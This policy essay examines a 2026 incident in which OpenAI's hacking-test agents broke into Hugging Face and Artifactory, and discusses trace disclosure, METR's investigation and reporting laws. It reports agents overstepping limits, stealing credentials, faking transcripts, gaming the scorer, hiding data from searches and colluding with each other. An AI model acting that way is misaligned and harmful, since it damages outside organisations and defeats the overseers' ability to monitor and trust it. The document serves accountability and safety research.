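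### What could go wrong

The agents' records contain working attacks. In July the agents used several zero-days in Artifactory and at least two in the way Hugging Face processed datasets. They also tried many attacks that failed against those systems but might succeed against others. Some of those attempts could involve flaws that nobody at OpenAI has recognised, and an attacker who read the records more carefully than OpenAI did would be the only one who knew about them.

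The records also contain credentials. The files HiddenLayer retrieved included a cloud key that expired the same night and a database credential that would work until its owner changed it. HiddenLayer reported both to the affected party and left them out of its publication. OpenAI's traces must contain many more, since the agents collected keys to dozens of services.

Other people's private data is harder to make safe than a password because its owner cannot replace it. The agents copied customers' datasets and records of how Hugging Face's systems fit together. HiddenLayer recovered one file containing 55 configuration records from Hugging Face's servers, and thought these records would give an attacker a blueprint for reaching further into the servers. Hugging Face can't redesign its infrastructure in the week it would take to change every password.

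The records also contain methods that would remain useful after every flaw they reveal had been fixed. The agents developed tools for controlling other people's servers, a system for dividing up work and techniques for faking transcripts. Criminals would read the records, and so would other AI agents. The July agents read the ExploitGym paper and its public code, and used what they found to produce the secret strings and to guess how a scorer might catch them. Later agents could probably use a public archive of attempts to fool a scorer in the same way.

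The last objection is that full records would reveal trade secrets. A chain of thought reveals something about how a developer trained its model, and a competitor can train its own model to imitate the reasoning. The length of a run also shows how much computing power the developer was willing to use on it.

### Separating security from commerce

This last concern is commercial, and OpenAI's restrictions on outside researchers show how much it mattered. Wijk and colleagues quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI let them quote only thirty in the public version, "for IP reasons", so they paraphrased some of the others. The limit can't have done much for security, because an attacker can learn nearly as much from a paraphrase as from the original. OpenAI also redacted details of the transcripts' length and of how it had trained and used the research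 model, again citing intellectual property.

A developer is entitled to some protection when its agents' records are released. OpenAI never meant to release this research model, but it is similar in size to one that OpenAI sells and presumably shares some of its training methods, so a thousand full transcripts could be valuable to a competitor. A hundred short quotations would be of very little use for training a model, but the public could learn a good deal from them about why the agents attacked an unrelated organisation.

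The Next Web suggested that OpenAI has another commercial reason for reluctance, because full traces would show competitors and researchers how its systems behave without their usual restraints. That information may be useful to competitors, but it is also what researchers want the traces for, so a developer shouldn't present disclosing it as a security risk.

### How coordinated disclosure works

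Security researchers have long had a procedure for publishing dangerous information about software. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure usually goes like this:

1. The finder tells the software's maker about the flaw privately, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and agrees a timetable with the finder.
3. The maker writes a fix, which the finder often helps to test.
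4. The maker releases the fix with a public warning and a catalogue number, so that users know to install it.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, often after giving users some time to upgrade.

The finder normally sets a deadline, because a maker without one may leave the flaw unfixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, gives makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details. It allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for reports of flaws, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists.

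OpenAI followed this procedure fairly closely with JFrog. The flaw it reported on 6 July had let agents turn an ordinary Artifactory login into an administrator's. OpenAI helped JFrog reproduce this flaw and the later ones, and checked the fixes. Fortune (2026) reported that by 29 July JFrog had confirmed a fix for the flaw behind the escape. OpenAI described how several of the attacks worked on 26 August, 51 days after its first report to JFrog and 29 days after it named the product. The 29 days are close to the month that Project Zero allows for upgrades.

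The procedure's weakness is that it starts only when a person notices the flaw. Here agents found the flaws, and nobody was reading their records. The agents exploited the login flaw on 26 June, ten days before OpenAI told JFrog. From 9 July they used another zero-day to plant a false file in Artifactory's store, and OpenAI did not discover what they were doing until at least 19 July. Delangue told Forlini that analysing agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" and that he didn't know why AI companies were not doing it. A developer that runs hacking tests has to read the results promptly, or it will hold zero-days without knowing it.

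Publicity can also fail at the fourth step. One of the attacks on Hugging Face exploited a flaw in fsspec, an open-source library for reading files. Boyd Kane, a researcher who normally evaluates language models, found that the fix was titled "small safety improvements" and that the flaw had no catalogue number, so other organisations that use the library had little reason to install the fix quickly.

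### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Research from before AI agents supports both sides. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) searched records from 11 million computers and found that attackers had used zero-days for about ten months on average before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, attacks increased, in some cases by a factor of up to 100,000. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks also jumped when a maker released a fix for a flaw that had been secret, then gradually declined. In favour of disclosure, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that it made a maker about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

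So publication attracts attackers and also speeds up repairs. AI has made attackers faster. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, gave a GPT-4 agent 15 real flaws. It exploited 87% of them with the public description and 7% without it. Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, used AI agents to build working attacks from the public records of 428 out of 841 flaws, at under $3 each.

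On 19 July, for example, OpenAI's own agents in its research environment noticed that their machine ran a version of Linux with a recently disclosed flaw. They fetched a published attack, adapted it and took over the machine. Publication helped the agents, but OpenAI could also have read the same warning and updated the machine first.

These results make a strong case for waiting to publish a trace until a fix is available and people have had time to install it. They also weaken the case for secrecy after that, because if an agent can build an attack from a short description for a few dollars, withholding the trace does little to stop a criminal who already has the description. None of these studies tested the effect of publishing an agent's reasoning, so the evidence on that question is thin.

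Some of the July material was already public. Kane, who has no security background, asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to look for leftovers from the attack. In about a day it found attack files in a public archive of dataset settings, and he recognised some because their names appeared in Hugging Face's timeline. He had no special access and hardly any trouble with the model's safety filters. The archive was later taken down. Hugging Face's openness had helped a well-meaning outsider find what the clean-up had missed, but a criminal could have run the same search. HiddenLayer's files also remained available to researchers who subscribe to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Withholding the traces therefore adds less security than it seems to, at least with regard to the methods used against Hugging Face.

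### Sorting a trace

The record of a single run contains very different kinds of material, though people argue about "the traces" as if they were one thing. In the hypothetical example below, OpenAI has to prepare the record of an agent that took part in the attack on 11 July. The waiting times for disclosing flaws follow Project Zero's practice, and the rest are judgements based on what happened in July.

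| Content | Example | Who could misuse it | What would make it safe | Earliest sensible release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched flaw | The Artifactory login flaw | Criminals attacking organisations that have not upgraded | A fix, a public warning and time to install it | About 30 days after the fix |
| Unpatched flaw | A zero-day that nobody has yet reported | Any capable attacker, immediately | Telling the maker and cutting the passage | 30 days after the fix, or 90 days after the report if there is no fix |
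| Credential | The database credential with no expiry date | Anyone who can copy and paste | The owner replaces it, and a label stands in for it | Never; the label can appear at once |
| Private data | A customer's dataset, or Hugging Face's configuration records | Criminals and the owner's competitors | A description of its type and size instead | Only with the owner's consent |
| Attack method | Controlling a server through a public dataset | Less skilled criminals, and later AI agents | A description without working code | After the fixes; code only to vetted defenders |
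| Agent reasoning | Treating "GO" as authorisation | Mainly competing developers | Removing secrets and limiting the quantity | With the first technical report |
| Prompt | The ExploitGym instructions | Almost nobody | Removing internal names and addresses | With the first public account |

The reasoning and the prompt are the two safest items to release and also the most useful for understanding why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI nevertheless described the attacks on Artifactory and Hugging Face in some technical detail, but quoted the reasoning sparingly and left out the prompt. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the prompt was missing and got no reply from OpenAI about it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would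 fail. The exact wording would show how plainly the agents were disobeying, and it is hard to see what harm publishing it could do.

The released records should replace each credential with its own label and use that label throughout. If a stolen key always appears as "Credential 12", readers can follow it from the agent that found it to the agents that used it, but they can't log in with it.

The different kinds of material are hard to separate because they are mixed together, sometimes within one sentence. An agent working out whether an attack is permitted will often describe the attack. Agents also split files into fragments and encoded them in the message board's folder names, so a simple search would miss many passwords. Wijk and colleagues counted about 6,000 such files, in over a million pieces.

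There is also a very large amount of text to check. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Even at one million tokens each, they would come to roughly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to check full time. OpenAI would have to use AI to do the redaction, and Wijk and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents they used to analyse the same material were often unreliable. Errors in redaction are harder to correct than errors in analysis, because nobody can take back a password once it is on the internet. That risk is a good reason not to publish everything, even after every flaw has a fix.

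### Releasing part of the record

A redacted sample would avoid most of this problem. Thirty transcripts, at the same low estimate of their length, would take ten people about a month to check. The sample could include the most important agents, such as the one that started the message board and the one that coordinated the work, along with some that refused and some picked at random. Someone outside the company should choose the sample, or readers will doubt it as they doubt OpenAI's excerpts. Anthropic published one transcript from its own incidents in July, so developers can do this on a small scale.

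Giving vetted researchers the unredacted records is quicker and safer. They can examine the attack methods as well as the agents' reasoning, and check whether a redaction hides anything important. But the public then has to trust the researchers, who depend on the developer for access and for permission to publish.

Delaying release works well for software flaws, and to some extent for trade secrets, since the reasoning of an old model loses its commercial value as better ones appear. It doesn't protect private data. A year's delay would protect OpenAI's methods very effectively, but it would be of little help to anyone running a hacking evaluation in the meantime. Other organisations were running similar tests that summer, and AISI's agents began acting against outsiders four days after OpenAI's admission.

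Defenders need technical indicators, which are much simpler than the full records, and they need them sooner. These are the traces an attacker leaves in other people's logs, such as network addresses, account names and file names. The owner of a key that the agents took from Hugging Face could search for these traces to find out whether anyone had used it. Ticong argued more broadly that the developer has to start sharing information privately with affected companies well before any public report. Indicators reveal nothing about how a model reasons, and a developer has no good reason to withhold them for more than a few days unless publishing them would expose another victim.

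### What OpenAI has released

The public record up to mid-September contains excerpts published by OpenAI but no complete trace, and no later release is known. OpenAI's post of 26 August includes about fifteen short passages of reasoning and a few messages between agents. The technical report it published that day quotes a short note in which an agent asked for a missing file, but it contains no code and omits the example messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at the Black Hat conference three weeks earlier. Most of the other published excerpts are the thirty quotations that OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to use.

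Some of the original reasons for caution no longer apply. For any flaw that OpenAI reported to JFrog in July, even the 90-day deadline had passed by the end of October. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials months ago, and any others can be replaced with labels in the released records. The remaining obstacles to releasing a redacted sample are the work of preparing it, the need for consent from the people whose data it contains, and OpenAI's wish to keep its models' reasoning private.

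## The case for outside investigators

Outside researchers can check a developer's account of an incident by reading the unredacted records on its premises, without attack code or passwords being published. METR explained how this could work in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's admission. METR is a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, for instance by carrying out cyberattacks or resisting shutdown. A propensity is a tendency to do something, rather than the ability to do it.

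METR already had evidence that the July attack was not an isolated case. A study it published in May of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically. For the most serious ones, it wanted independent researchers to lead the investigation or at least review it in depth.

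An outside investigation would first establish what the agents did, which models took part, and which safeguards were on. It would also examine how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, whether they deceived people or colluded with one another, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the root cause in the models' training. They would ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause or only the symptoms.

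METR said that to answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with AI classifiers, which could count how often similar behaviour occurred during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data and sees whether the behaviour changes. METR acknowledged that all this could take weeks or months, so it also suggested narrower first inquiries that would give the public the basic facts sooner.

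The proposal also covers how investigators should share their findings. METR begins its own reports by stating what the developer removed and whether this affected the conclusions, so readers at least know when something important is missing.

Nearly all of METR's questions are about the model. This reflects what METR is good at, but people were responsible for some of the worst failures before the July attack.

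### The terms OpenAI set

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July, the day after METR published its proposal, and the work began that evening. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total.

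The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. None concerned what any employee knew or decided.

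Wijk and colleagues listed what they had to leave out, and the gap between METR's proposal and the agreement is large:

| What METR proposed | What the researchers got |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model, which made up about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the message board |
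| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
| The origin of the behaviour in training | Out of scope |
| Whether the agents would have done worse | Out of scope |
| Whether the developer's fixes would work | Out of scope |

The researchers' scope also excluded whether the July attack belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and OpenAI's own investigation. They could not look into whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

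OpenAI set the period of the inquiry as 26 June to 13 July. It told the researchers that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The researchers were not allowed to check the claim about Artifactory. Nearly all the transcripts they examined came from 7 to 13 July, the dates Fortune gave for the inquiry. Two of OpenAI's three early warnings, those of 27 June and 5 July, fell within the formal period, but the researchers couldn't examine how staff had handled them because none of the seven questions covered it. The period also excluded the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

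OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It had agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, which is why the public knows so much about the restrictions. OpenAI redacted passages, limited the quotations of raw reasoning to thirty, and commented on drafts. In response to the comments, the researchers changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They wrote that, apart from the redactions they described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

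METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August, so a gift of this size was unlikely to sway it. But the researchers also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI's filters against hacking work interfered with the analysis until the company let them use a version without filters. OpenAI also raised the amount of text they could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Without this help, they could not have got through the material in six days.

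### What the researchers found

Roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the 1,200 had tasks that they could not complete by the permitted method. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be successfully attacked by that method. ExploitGym includes such programs because it isn't always possible to tell in advance whether a flaw can lead to a working attack. The answer to OpenAI's seventh question is therefore yes. An agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for ways to cheat, and in ExploitGym it tends to look in other versions of the software and on the internet.

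Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could produce the correct flag for any task. From then on they mainly tried to learn how to fool the scorer, because they mistakenly believed it would check how they had obtained the flag.

The agents also helped one another to a degree that self-interest can't easily explain. Some took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to others. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and unrelated to their assignments, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research and they were inclined to help their peers.

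One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain this. It was probably the best lead on the root cause, but the investigators could not follow it because training was out of scope. OpenAI examined the training in its technical report, but nobody outside the company has checked that part of its work.

These findings changed OpenAI's first account in two ways. About 19 in 20 of the attacking agents were copies of the research model, so the "combination" of two models that OpenAI had described in July was very uneven. The researchers also corrected OpenAI's claim that the agents' motive was to steal the answers to the test.

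The correction matters because the two motives call for different remedies. If agents are trying to get the answers, a developer can hide the answers better. But if they are trying to fool whatever judges their work, every test and training run with an automated scorer has the same problem. Developers use these scorers both to train models and to decide whether the models are safe, so a model that learns to deceive one scorer may well try to deceive others.

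### How strong the evidence is

The researchers checked whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample could show how agents carried out the attack, but it was bound to overstate how common participation was. The researchers said in their drafts that the data was incomplete. OpenAI responded by giving them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, which it found through a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

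To test this larger set, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is much stronger evidence than a company's assurance that it has handed everything over. OpenAI also said that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw nothing to suggest otherwise.

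The extra visits also corrected mistakes. Until the third visit, the researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects rather than a name agents had given themselves. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the published report would probably have been wrong about how the agents organised themselves.

A more serious weakness is that nobody could run the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. There are good security reasons to lock away a model that has just broken into another company. But Wijk and colleagues could not do the kind of reruns that had overturned Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents, so their account of the agents' motives relies on what the agents wrote and did in July. That evidence is fairly good, since hundreds of agents spent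 days on projects that make sense only if they were trying to fool the scorer. However, it doesn't show what they would have done if, for example, someone had told them plainly that no such check existed.

The researchers also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read for them, and about 5% of the attacking agents were copies of Sol. Sol often described the agents' behaviour too favourably. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a misleading description, but Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the change.

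Wijk and colleagues found no case of Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Using a model from another company would reduce this risk. OpenAI would probably object to sending its transcripts to a competitor's servers, but investigators could run a freely downloadable model on machines inside OpenAI. The risk is tolerable for the July attack because the agents were not trying to mislead human investigators and left an enormous amount of evidence. It would be much worse if the agents had planned for an investigation.

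### Investigating by permission

METR and Redwood could do this work only because OpenAI let them. In a footnote, the researchers disclosed that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

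This admission is unusually frank, but it is also a problem, because readers can't know which sentences would have been harsher if METR had not needed OpenAI's cooperation next time. The report doesn't seem to hold back much about the agents, and it states the limits OpenAI placed on the researchers. OpenAI's management had less to fear from the report, which did not examine management's conduct.

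METR's concern about discouraging developers is still reasonable. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with outsiders during a crisis, and much of the coverage was unflattering. Meta published almost nothing about its own incident. After the next intrusion, a developer might well prefer Meta's approach if sharing information brought more criticism than secrecy did. The researchers called the exercise "an excellent precedent", and it was one for access to transcripts. But the next developer can also treat OpenAI's restrictions as normal and offer the same terms or worse.

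METR's later work with Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had little confidential information to reveal. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

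METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

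Neither of these was an investigation of an incident, and three engagements are too few to establish a rule. But they suggest that a right to redact matters more as access improves, because investigators with more access see more that the company wants to hide. An inquiry into a break-in should need less redaction than a study of how a company does its research, because most of what the public needs to know about what happened in July concerns what the agents did to other people's systems, and that isn't a trade secret.

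Anthropic has also asked METR to investigate its intrusions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) announced a signed agreement with METR on 9 September. By then, preparing for the inquiry had already uncovered the January intrusion. Anthropic's first search had missed it partly because the company had relied on AI agents so that it could disclose quickly.

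METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on Anthropic. On 23 November, its list of updates included two reviews of Anthropic's risk report and a summary of tests on a new Claude model, but nothing on the intrusions. The list omits the August report on OpenAI too, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing was published. If the inquiry is still going on, it has already taken much longer than the four weeks between METR's agreement with OpenAI and the publication of that report. The inquiry could be more thorough, or just less urgent.

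Outside investigators create a security risk because secrets can leak from them too. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had earlier in the year stolen one of its keys for using public AI models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Working on OpenAI's premises reduced this risk, and investigators should probably do the same in future inquiries that involve unpatched flaws.

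In October METR also reported on a test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, which the August inquiry had not covered. One METR employee and one Redwood employee had spent three weeks on the test and had found several new weaknesses. This partly makes up for the omission, and OpenAI deserves credit for allowing it. But the test was a separate project, done with separate permission, and it did not examine the decisions OpenAI's staff had made in June and July.

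### METR in the Senate

On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate's homeland security committee at a hearing on attacks by AI agents. His written statement, which METR published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), opens by arguing that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do.

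Painter told senators that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of the agents' much more ambitious effort to cheat on their tests (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said the agents had spent days trying to conceal the cheating. He put the number of agents in the evaluation at about 10,000, but Wijk and colleagues had written "tens of thousands", so the total is uncertain. Both accounts gave the same figures for the message board and the attack.

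The subcommittee's chairman said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, so the senators could not question the person best placed to answer for OpenAI's decision to restart the tests. But because of the August investigation, they could question someone from an organisation that had seen the transcripts. Without it, they would have had to rely on OpenAI's written accounts and Hugging Face's logs.

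### The air-accident model

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation the way OpenAI restricted this one (Fortune, 2026). Fortune itself called for a regulator that could investigate such incidents and force AI companies to hand over evidence.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI developed the idea in a Guardian article, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Several state attorneys general were interested in the case, but no government agency had both the authority and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

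Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air crashes. The NTSB can legally order people to produce evidence or testify, speak to airline employees and hire outside experts. Airlines must preserve wreckage and records for it. The new body would have similar powers and could bring in organisations such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only when an incident met clear criteria, and would investigate only that incident. Confidential information would have legal protection, and a single agency would be in charge so that companies did not face several inquiries at once.

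Some features of the NTSB that the quoted passages don't mention also suit AI incidents well. The board depends on the expertise of the companies it investigates. Aircraft and engine makers send engineers to help establish the facts, but the board runs the investigation and writes the conclusions. It cannot fine anyone, and people suing for damages may not use its reports as evidence, which makes companies less afraid of cooperating.

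The board's handling of cockpit voice recordings offers a model for handling an agent's chain of thought. American law forbids the board to release the recordings, because pilots' last words are private, but the board publishes a written transcript of the parts it considers relevant to the accident. If an investigator of AI incidents worked in the same way, it could keep full traces confidential and still quote as much of the agents' reasoning as its conclusions required, without a limit of thirty passages set by the developer.

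If a body like this had existed in July 2026, it could have investigated events from the first warning in May through the break-ins to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It could have asked the on-call staff why they advised against stopping the evaluation, and who approved the restart. It could have ordered OpenAI to keep the research model available for investigators to run securely. It could have examined Irregular's test environment once, on behalf of every developer that had used it.

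One serious practical objection is that outside investigations can be slow. The NTSB usually takes a year or more to finish a major investigation, and by then developers will probably have replaced every model involved. Wijk and colleagues, however, published within a month of signing their agreement. The NTSB partly solves the problem by issuing a preliminary report after about 30 days, much like the narrower first inquiries METR proposed.

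A new agency would also struggle to hire people who understand these models, since AI companies pay them far more than a government can. Contracting the work to METR or Redwood would help. Both organisations would still need good relations with developers for their other work, but they would no longer need a developer's permission to investigate, and the agency could decide what to publish.

Creating a government investigative body would take time. Arnold and Llerena's proposal needs an act of Congress, and the government's earlier attempt to copy the NTSB for hacking incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, never had the power to compel evidence. Until Congress acts, most affected parties can rely only on voluntary investigations, and METR is right to want more of them. Developers could improve these investigations without a new law by letting investigators choose which dates and questions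 to cover, and by limiting redactions to security risks, private data and specific trade secrets.

Subpoenas would remove METR's fear of losing future access over a critical report, but developers would still decide how hard to look for incidents. Intrusions are less visible than plane crashes, and even an agency with every power that Arnold and Llerena want would not have known about Anthropic's until Anthropic searched its own files. Senator Andy Kim worried at the September hearing that companies might never report many such incidents.

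## The case for reporting required by law

Kim's worry was well founded. In November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to Rijo's trade-press account of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (2026).

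This gap is the main argument for a legal duty to report. A developer that discloses voluntarily decides which incidents the public hears about, and it has the strongest reason to disclose an incident when somebody else is likely to reveal it anyway. OpenAI published its first account of the July attack five days after Hugging Face's notice. Its agents had also hijacked a German website in May, but the public learned of that from Reuters in September, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Meta confirmed its incident only after a journalist found out about it.

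Supporters of mandatory reporting want legislators to decide which incidents a developer must report, who receives the report and how soon. California, New York and the European Union have all written rules of this kind. The July attack was a difficult case for these rules because the agents' actions against other people's systems were serious, but nobody was hurt, and the agents were supposed to be taking a test.

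### California's definition of an incident

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that a fixed threshold will miss newer models that are just as powerful but need less computing to train. If OpenAI's research model fell below the threshold, the law would not apply to it.

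A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

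A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) adds that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The report can be short, but it must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

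Large developers must also send the Office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage those risks, although Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

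### Why the July attack didn't count

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. Most parts of the definition clearly were not met. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, and Hugging Face's losses were far below $1 billion.

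The deception category is more debatable. Some agents faked their own records, and the exception for evaluations designed to bring out deception seems not to apply, because ExploitGym was built to test hacking ability. But most of the known deception was aimed at the automated scorer, which was not one of the controls meant to contain the agents. The agents got past those controls mainly by exploiting software. The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Seven hundred agents attacking a company together might be enough, but the argument is far from certain to succeed.

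Whether OpenAI had to report the incident therefore depended less on the evaluation than on whether anyone was injured. If an agent had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report it even if the agent was taking a test.

Legislators had deliberately narrowed the definition. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 replaced a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested or because technical controls failed critically. The bill did not require an injury, and the July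 attack fits its wording well.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower one had been a mistake. The governor's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Mission Local noted that the law hadn't covered the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models either.

OpenAI also wanted a stronger law. In August it argued that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed the original bill, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A stronger law was probably in OpenAI's interest as well as the public's, because a company that has already been criticised for disclosing loses little if its competitors have to disclose too.

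SB 53 can still apply indirectly to what happened in July. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't, even if nobody was hurt. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments that covered loss of control and had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

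### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature had passed that June was close to SB 1047 and would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the July incident fell outside that wording.

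The governor agreed to sign on condition that the legislature brought the act closer to California's law, which it did through amendments in 2026. The definition of an incident now follows California's closely, so the July attack would probably fall outside it for the same reasons. The main improvement is that a developer must report faster, within 72 hours, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover any of the incidents of 2026.

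Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If it also follows California's definition, three states' laws will omit the same kind of event.

### The European Union's rules

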